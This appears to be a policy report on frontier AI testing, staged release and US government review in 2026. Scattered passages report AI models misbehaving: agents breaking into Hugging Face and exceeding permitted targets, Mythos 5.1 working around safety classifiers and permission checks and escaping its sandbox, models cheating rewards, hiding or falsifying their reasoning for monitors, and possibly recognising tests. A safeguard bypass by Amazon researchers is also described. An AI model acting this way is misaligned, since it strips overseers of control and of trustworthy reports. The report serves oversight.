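After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a hard or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. The improvement may well be real, but a model that had learned to recognise this kind of test would also score 0%.

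Testers can also look for evidence in a model's reasoning and in records of how it behaves inside the company. METR read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, the written reasoning that users do not normally see. METR supports OpenAI's practice of not training the model to make that reasoning look better, since such training would pressure the model to hide its intentions. METR says that nobody can establish from ordinary pre-release tests alone whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because the question requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

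### Comparing a score with a cut-off

Even a perfectly scored test gives an uncertain result if the model takes it only a few times. Under a hypothetical rule, a model crosses a cyber threshold if it can finish The Last Ones at least half the time. Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs in AISI's first evaluation. A later checkpoint, a version saved after further training, finished 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The later checkpoint scored above the threshold and the other two scored below it, but ten runs are too few to be confident that their true success rates fall on the same sides.

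A model's true success rate is the share of runs it would complete successfully if it were run a very large number of times. A 95% interval contains the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed result. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, the upper end of the interval is the true rate that would give it a 2.5% chance of 3 or fewer successes, and the lower end is the rate that would give it a 2.5% chance of 3 or more.

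| Runs finished | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 (hypothetical) | 0% | 0 to 31% |
| 3 of 10 (first Mythos Preview version, GPT-5.5) | 30% | 7 to 65% |
| 6 of 10 (later Mythos Preview checkpoint) | 60% | 26 to 88% |
| 120 of 200 (hypothetical) | 60% | 53 to 67% |

Both of the ranges from AISI's results include 50%, so ten runs are too few to show whether any of these models is above or below that threshold. A model with a true success rate of 50% would complete three or fewer of ten runs 17% of the time, and six or more 38% of the time. The two versions of Mythos Preview might not differ on this test. If both had a true success rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more runs about a quarter of the time by chance alone. The other simulation, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of improvement, as the later checkpoint completed it in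 3 of 10 attempts.

More runs would help, but a model that keeps finishing 60% of them would need a little over a hundred before the interval excluded 50%. At 100 million tokens each, one test of one model would use more than ten billion tokens. Counting the steps a model completes gives more information per run than recording only whether it finished, which is one reason AISI's averages are useful.

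A 50% line may also be too high, because an attacker who can try again does not need a reliable tool. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts has about a two-thirds chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. Low success rates are the hardest to detect in testing. The model in the earlier example succeeded only 5% of the time, which was enough for an attacker with fifty tries, but it would have a 60% chance of failing all ten of a tester's runs. A threshold for attacks should therefore specify how many tries the attacker gets as well as the score.

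### Comparing a model with people

Many thresholds refer to people, such as novices, experts or a mid-career engineer. AISI rates its shorter cyber tasks by how long a human expert would take. It timed experts on just over a third of these tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them, so the comparison with human experts is weakest at the task lengths the strongest models have now reached.

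An uplift trial directly compares people who use AI models with people who do not. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest such trial in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The participants worked by themselves for eight weeks on five tasks modelled on building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models had no safety classifiers, and the staff who marked the work did not know which group had produced it.

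Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

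Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that were tracked, more people got through in the AI group than in the other group. After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

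Faster progress without more finished work may or may not count as uplift, depending on the definition. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reserves "real uplift" for cases where AI raises an inexperienced person's practical skills to competence. Hong and colleagues' main result shows no clear uplift by that standard. OpenAI's phrase "meaningful counterfactual assistance" is loose enough that the intermediate results might count.

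The effect was much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, where the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. Both trials used models from around the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, so newer models do not explain the difference in their results.

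The kind of work and the people doing it explain it better. A benchmark question states the problem, but a laboratory worker has to notice that something looks wrong before asking about it. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because practical technique is easier to show than to describe. People also used the models poorly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, and in Zhang and colleagues' study the models working alone often did better than the novices they were assisting. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and judge the answers better.

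### What the 2025 trial shows about 2026 models

The laboratory trial provides a baseline that was missing before. Very few untrained people completed the core tasks in eight weeks using only the internet, whereas experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% would. The models in the trial had only a small practical effect, even though one of them, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A high benchmark score therefore does not by itself show that a 2026 model would help a novice in a laboratory.

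But the trial sets no upper limit on what a 2026 model could do. The estimate that AI makes success at most 2.6 times as likely applies to mid-2025 models and to people with four hours of training in using them. Those models often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents, which was one thing that held participants back. Hong and colleagues name a newer specialised system that makes fewer such errors, and they warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

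The trial also leaves out expert users. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can let specialists test and refine far more designs than before. This is closer to the concern behind the highest tiers, such as Anthropic's CB-2, and could be a serious problem even if novices gained nothing.

### From a test score to harm

Estimating harm requires more information than a measured uplift. Hong and colleagues gave their participants an equipped laboratory and materials, and split the process into tasks that participants did not have to combine. A real attacker would have to find the equipment and materials, combine all the stages and avoid being caught. The attacker must also want to cause mass harm, and no test of a model can measure how many people do.

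The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* tried to connect the two. Its forecasters expected that if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people would be about twice as high. They thus expected much of the uplift to be lost in the other steps. Their forecast is an opinion about an event with few precedents, but it gives a developer a basis it would otherwise lack for choosing between, for example, 2x and 10x uplift as the trigger for safeguards.

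For hacking, the remaining steps are shorter because the model can carry out the attack itself. The main uncertainty is how real defences would change the result. AISI plans to test models on hardened networks with active monitoring and staff who respond to incidents, and to track how AI performs on real systems. Until then, a model's success in The Last Ones is good evidence that it could endanger a neglected company network, but weak evidence that it could endanger a bank.

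### Ruling danger out

These faults matter less for a model far below a threshold. OpenAI's framework notes that a model that fails a simplified task will probably fail the real one. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to just under six hours. It considered the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. Even if the estimate were wrong by a large margin, the model would still be a long way from automating AI research.

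Developers also rule out danger by comparing a model with a stronger one. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research because it did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test. This method takes little effort and is usually sound, but it works only if the stronger model was itself below the threshold, and it can't be used on the strongest model.

The method fails when a model does well on every proxy, as happened in biology around 2025. A researcher who helped run the laboratory trial writes in a post for METR (2026) that companies could use biology benchmarks to help rule out risk while models did worse than experts, but that models now beat experts on most of them. A test that every strong model passes is saturated and can no longer distinguish a model just above a threshold from one far beyond it.

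AISI's shorter cyber tasks also became too easy to measure the strongest models in 2026. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length, known as the time horizon, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have taken more than two years to reach 12 hours, the length of the longest task in the set. By May, Mythos Preview was completing the six longest tasks every time. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

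Developers then have to rely much more on judgement. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for its earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Whether such help reaches the threshold depends on how one reads a few words in the definition, so two careful reviewers could disagree about the same results.

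New trials could provide better evidence, but they are slow. The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, and cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out while it was under way. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The METR post therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year, covering several models at once, and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model.

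A dangerous model could therefore be in use for months before a trial reveals the danger. The proposal allows that risk only where developers can tighten the safeguards afterwards, which excludes open-weight models. Under the proposal, companies should also build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests probably took months to develop.

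### Who runs the tests

The developer has the best access to the model and the strongest reason to conclude that it is below the threshold. The developer can test versions throughout training, remove refusals, inspect internal logs and try many harnesses. Nine of the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* specify when or how often the developer will test. The developer usually also chooses the tests, judges the results and loses money if the release is late.

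Outside evaluators have less access than the developer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could use the final model, a version without its usual restrictions and the raw chain of thought, all through OpenAI's API. OpenAI also supplied a guide to its harness, answers to a questionnaire and information about internal incidents. This is more access than an ordinary customer gets, but METR could see only the incidents OpenAI chose to share.

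METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR and OpenAI informally agreed that the review would check only for confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR advises against treating the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". An evaluator paid by the developer would have a further reason to avoid offending it.

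Sometimes the public learns the results of outside testing mainly from the developer. In its document on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that METR's testing was consistent with its own assessment. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" in that document, citing incidents in cyber evaluations. This shows that a company can publish findings that go against its own interest, but readers still depend on its account.

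A government institute does not depend on the developer for income and can use information that a company may not have. AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and the American review of new models uses a classified benchmark. AISI tested Mythos Preview before deployment and later received a newer checkpoint. The newer checkpoint got stronger results, which shows that one early test does not establish what a model can do. AISI's two reports on the model do not give the terms of its access or how much time it had for testing. An institute without a legal right to test needs the developer's cooperation.

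| Tester | Access | Time | Main limit on independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | All versions, logs and training records | During training, then usually days or weeks before release | Wants to release the model |
| METR, for GPT-5.6 Sol | Final and unrestricted versions and raw reasoning, through an API | Not published | Developer approves the report |
| AISI, for Mythos Preview | Successive checkpoints, with up to 100 million tokens per run | Not published | May need the developer's cooperation |

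Under California's SB 53, public bodies are meant to verify what large developers claim about their risks. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on implementing the law, concludes that the state will need to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment. To check OpenAI's finding on GPT-5.6 Sol, a state official would need at least the access METR had, and the right to publish the result without OpenAI's approval.

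## How developers release hosted models in stages

Tests before release cover a limited set of tasks, so developers cannot be sure what will happen when millions of people use a model. Developers therefore open access in stages and decide before each one whether to continue. A cautious release in 2026 had up to five stages: internal use, tests by outsiders, use by partners the company picks, use by customers who apply and pass checks, and general availability.

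### From GPT-2 to hosted models

OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a text generator whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. In February 2019 it published only the smallest version, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Because people could download the weights, OpenAI could not reverse any of these releases.

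Irene Solaiman, who had worked on that release, described a wider range of options in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Her gradient runs from fully closed models through staged release, hosted access, API access and downloadable weights to fully open ones. As releases become more open, more outsiders can study the model and the developer has less control over its use. Companies that host their models now release them in smaller steps within this range, and they vary the safeguards as well as who gets access.

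### The five stages

The table shows the usual pattern, though companies often merge stages or skip them.

| Stage | Who has access | Safeguards | What the developer learns | What moves the model forward or back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Employees | Monitoring of the model's actions | How it behaves in long, real tasks | Forward after a risk assessment; back to training, or a pause, after misbehaviour |
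| Outside testers | A few institutes and specialist firms | Isolated test environments | Abilities and faults the company missed | Forward if the results support the company's own assessment; a delay if they do not |
| Vetted partners | Organisations the developer picks | Monitoring, with few blocks on the partners' work | Whether the abilities are useful outside the laboratory | Forward when safeguards for a wider group are ready |
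| Verified customers | Applicants who pass published checks | Blocks that depend on the level of access | Which legitimate work the filters stop | Forward as more applicants qualify; withdrawal if they break the rules |
| General availability | Anyone with an account | The strictest filters | Ways round the filters, and false alarms, at full scale | Looser or tighter filters; suspension |

Internal use can reveal faults that short tests miss. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks. Very rarely, it also started helper agents with those checks switched off. This behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

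Outside testers inform the decision to release a model but cannot block the release. One tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and released the model. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the next version before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

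Meta adds a step called controlled deployment before general availability. A limited percentage of a product's users get the new model, as in an ordinary A/B test. If the model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than anything Meta has already deployed, Meta first makes a preliminary assessment. If the assessment shows materially higher risk, Meta must add safeguards before the trial begins.

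### Delaying a model or reserving some abilities

A developer can withhold a whole model from the public until the model is ready, or release it immediately but limit its dangerous abilities to vetted users. Anthropic used both approaches within about nine weeks.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than forty other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of the programme, that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. The partners were to find and repair such flaws in their own software before attackers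 had a comparable tool. According to an independent summary of the model's system card, also titled *Project Glasswing*, classifiers monitored these partners for misuse but did not block them.

Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, so it was off limits to everyone who wasn't given access, including people who wanted it for work unrelated to hacking.

On 9 June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced one model in two versions. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic has kept this arrangement for 5.1 and 5.2.

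Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but differ in the software around the model. According to Anthropic, a small detector called a probe reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) and flags any traffic that seems related to hacking. A separate language model then examines the flagged traffic, and both results determine whether the request is blocked. If it is, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces.

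Anthropic has to decide which hacking tasks to reserve for approved users. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code for any user, but by default it won't do so in compiled programs. Defenders normally have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled version. Defenders who also need to examine compiled programs have to apply for looser safeguards.

Fable 5's filters acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. Help Net Security reports that by November, early testing of Fable 5.2 had shown about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new filters are just as robust. If so, the drop came from blocking fewer harmless requests, but outsiders cannot easily confirm that from the number of blocks alone.

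OpenAI similarly reserved the full abilities of GPT-6 Astra, the model it had rated Critical for hacking, for a small group of vetted testers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September with a limited set of organisations and said paying ChatGPT and API customers would get access over the following days. Google began more cautiously with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September with restricted access.

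Reserving abilities works when the danger comes from what users ask for, but it is much less useful when the model itself misbehaves during ordinary work. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, did not reliably stay within its permissions in OpenAI's internal tests. A filter for hacking requests would not catch a model that exceeds its permissions while carrying out a harmless task. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October. By 25 November, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, had quoted a public price for GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI appears to have had a successor on sale within two months.

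### Identity checks, monitoring and revocation

To reserve an ability for certain users, a developer must know who is asking for it, see what they do with it and be able to withdraw their access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes how the company does this for hacking. The programme has had three levels of access since October 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
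|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorised test attacks and the development of attack tools | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None; the US government takes part in the review |

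Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm must prove its record, for example with an industry accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. These checks discourage criminals who need to stay anonymous and make it harder for someone who loses access to return under another name.

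Monitoring depends on stored records. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data, although organisations already exempt for Fable or Mythos can keep their exemptions. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* gives the retention period for those two models as 30 days for all traffic. Records help investigators connect requests that look innocent individually, like those the testers in the earlier Larch example used to obtain a working attack. This protection is weaker for exempt organisations.

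Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It forbids some uses, such as extortion and mass destruction of data, at every level of access. A government can also intervene, as the United States did when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But revoking access only stops future use, so a customer who has already obtained a working attack can keep it.

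Account security also matters, because a thief who steals an approved customer's login passes the identity check. Anthropic requires members to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Defense Access no longer permits long-lived keys. However, it asks organisations to attest that they have such controls, which is weaker evidence than an inspection.

Members also need separate approval before using the programme to serve customers. A security firm may use Claude for a client if its own staff run the model and review everything the client receives. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let the firm's customers prompt the model themselves, since those customers could then use the reserved abilities without passing any checks.

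Developers can unlock different abilities for different people. VKTR describes Anthropic's plan to give some biomedical researchers a version of a model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the hacking safeguards.

### Does the head start help defenders?

The best evidence for staged release is how many flaws defenders found while few others had the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview's first partners, about fifty organisations, had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 2 June. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

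Finding a flaw protects users only once someone fixes it and they install the fix. Anthropic says the new bottleneck is checking, disclosing and patching flaws. CyberScoop reports that Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, was used to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 700 a week. At that rate, patching 10,000 flaws would take about fourteen weeks. CyberScoop also cites a joint report by three security organisations, which concluded that in the near term organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers who use AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

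Mozilla's experience with Firefox is more encouraging. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead described working with successive Claude models all year, with fewer and subtler bugs left after each round. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1, according to the account Help Net Security quotes. Even a well-resourced project therefore needs early access to each stronger model.

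Defenders' head start may also be short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. OpenAI rated Astra Critical three months later, though it also restricted the model's hacking abilities. Defenders lose most of their advantage once someone releases a comparable model without such limits.

Guillemet, a security executive quoted in Cyber Daily, argues that attackers have already had equivalent abilities for months and that safeguards fail against even lazy attempts to get round them. He points to a wave of attacks, but that does not show which tools the attackers used. Anthropic's own tests suggest that breaking Fable 5.1's safeguards is extremely difficult, though not impossible. Those tests are more specific than Guillemet's claim, but they come from the company selling the model.

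The other argument for staging is that developers can find problems while few people have access to the model. A small stage usually reveals common faults but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose a developer monitors 10,000 sessions and finds no serious misuse. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, ten million sessions after general release would include about 3,000 cases. Vetted security teams are also much less likely than the public to attempt misuse, so their good record is weak evidence of how well the filters will work after general release.

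### Who gets in, and who gets in anyway

Staged release lets a private company decide who can defend themselves with the best tools. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) describes organisations that spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The June expansion of Project Glasswing covered more than 15 countries, and *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency got access. But tbreak notes that Anthropic at first released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations.

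Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced tools. Even if the total is only 200,000, the roughly 200 organisations with access in June were about one in a thousand of these. A small hospital may run the same vulnerable software as a large bank but have fewer people to protect it.

Developers can partly offset unequal access to a model by sharing its results. Claude Security uses Mythos to scan code and suggest repairs for any Claude Enterprise customer, including those outside the verification programme. In August, Anthropic also created a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Repairs to shared software protect everyone who installs them, including people without access to the model.

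Wider access makes leaks more likely. If each approved organisation had a 1% chance per year of a stolen login, and the thefts were independent, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 39% with fifty organisations and 87% with two hundred. A VKTR headline refers to a report that an unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's most dangerous model days after launch, but this is weak evidence of what the group could do. A stolen login is less serious than stolen weights because the developer can close the account when it notices the theft.

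### No agreed rule for the next step

Developers publish the conditions for joining a stage, but rarely the evidence they need before opening the next one. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that general release of Mythos-level abilities would need highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later, it launched Fable 5 to the public. The launch was compatible with the earlier statement because Anthropic withheld the hacking abilities and used deliberately overbroad filters, but an outsider could not have predicted it from that statement.

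A model's capability tier does not by itself determine how widely the developer releases it. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber tiers but still restricted it, because its test results were strong and it was getting closer to the upper tier. OpenAI placed Astra in its highest tier and chose a similar access arrangement, releasing the model publicly but reserving some of its abilities.

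A clearer rule could state in advance how much effort it must take to break the filters, how many serious incidents the developer will tolerate, and what share of known flaws defenders must have fixed. It would also need a deadline for review, because a developer could otherwise keep a useful model restricted indefinitely. The rule would let outsiders see when commercial pressure had led a developer to release a model early. A developer would still have to depart from it when something unexpected went wrong.

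### Models that stay inside the company

In November 2026 several outlets reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their strongest models were too dangerous to release. These reports go back to one Axios article from 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* and Parekh's newsletter both retell it, so they do not confirm it independently.

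Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and hard, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The article says "many" employees believe the models cannot be released safely, but it gives no number, so it is unclear how common this view is.

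The sources worried that, in reinforcement learning, more capable models get better at winning rewards by cheating, even if that means bypassing a safeguard. They also worried that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Published findings are similar but less severe. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and treated this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

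One proposal is for companies to keep their strongest models internal and sell narrower products built on them, for example in science or mathematics. This would prevent outsiders from misusing a model directly, but it would not stop a model from escaping its limits during internal work. Unreleased models took part in the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed pre-training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

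Internal-only use would also widen the gap between what the companies and everyone else can do. An unreleased Claude model helped an Anthropic mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. The gap is in computing power as well as model quality. Parekh estimates that one Anthropic research run used 31 million tokens in 36 hours, about ten times what the $200-a-month plan with the highest limits would allow in that time.

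Outsiders would know less about unreleased models, because companies publish much of their information about a model's risks when they release it. Meta promises to regularly assess the catastrophic risk from its internal use of models and to give the relevant authorities a summary where appropriate. That would keep some officials informed, but Meta decides when a summary is appropriate, and the public might learn of a dangerous model only after an accident.

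## Government review before release in the United States

In June 2026 the US government began to take a direct part in deciding when developers release their most capable models. President Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit such models for review. Within four weeks his administration had forced one company to withdraw two models and asked another to limit a launch.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

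Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The benchmark measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and includes a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

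The order covers models based on their hacking ability alone, with no compute floor or company-size test. A model that could help design a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
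- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days in the order end when the developer releases the model to partners. This can be long before public release, which news reports often describe as the end of the period. If the developer of Larch, the hypothetical model from the first section, used the full 30 days and then kept to its schedule of six weeks with vetted security teams and another month with business customers, the government would have the model about 100 days before the public.

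Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. The order therefore gives developers no duty to submit a model and no claim if the reviewers take too long.

An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but cancelled hours beforehand, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR's Sean Cooksey called the shorter period only a minor win for the industry, because the government still sets the standard for which models are covered.

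Axios' *AI+ Government* pointed out that the order gives no role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that already tested models for safety. But CAISI did test the safeguards in the first dispute, which began ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received an export control directive on 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

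The Commerce Department issued the directive under its powers over exports, which also cover giving controlled technology to a foreigner within the United States. It did not rely on Executive Order 14409, whose framework did not yet exist. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said the government's letter contained no specific details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic later tested other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but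 CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also says the capabilities in Amazon's report were well short of the cutting edge.

The administration's better argument was that a small bypass of Fable 5's safeguards could be a warning of a larger one, rather than the flaws themselves. Fable 5 shares its weights with a model that Anthropic considered better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, and only its safeguards kept those abilities from the public. CyberScoop reports that officials feared a larger bypass. Anthropic said, however, that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a bypass that worked broadly.

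Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates of the restoration, and government letters agree with them.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | Commerce issues the directive; Anthropic suspends both |
| 26 June | Commerce allows Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

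Press accounts say the standoff lasted between two and about three weeks. The controls were in place for 18 days, and the public had no access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in his letter of 30 June that exporting the models no longer required a licence (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

Anthropic had by then trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards in place when Commerce suspended the model.

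Part of the problem was that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic is now drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two criteria. The scale would give both sides the same criteria to argue about, though it would not settle when the government should intervene.

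Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to models and their safeguards, staff to work with, and computing power for their tests. The order calls only for access to covered models.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but instead launched a preview that day for a small group of partners. The company said it had done so at the government's request, in a notice quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it could. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July.

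Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government who was participating. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the government vetted the partners, and PYMNTS says the government approved them. The government has much more control if it can reject partners than if it is only told who they are.

The request also went beyond Executive Order 14409. The order's 30-day period comes before a developer gives a model to partners, and the order includes no waiting period between release to partners and release to the public. OpenAI's thirteen-day restriction fell between those two releases.

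### The confidential framework

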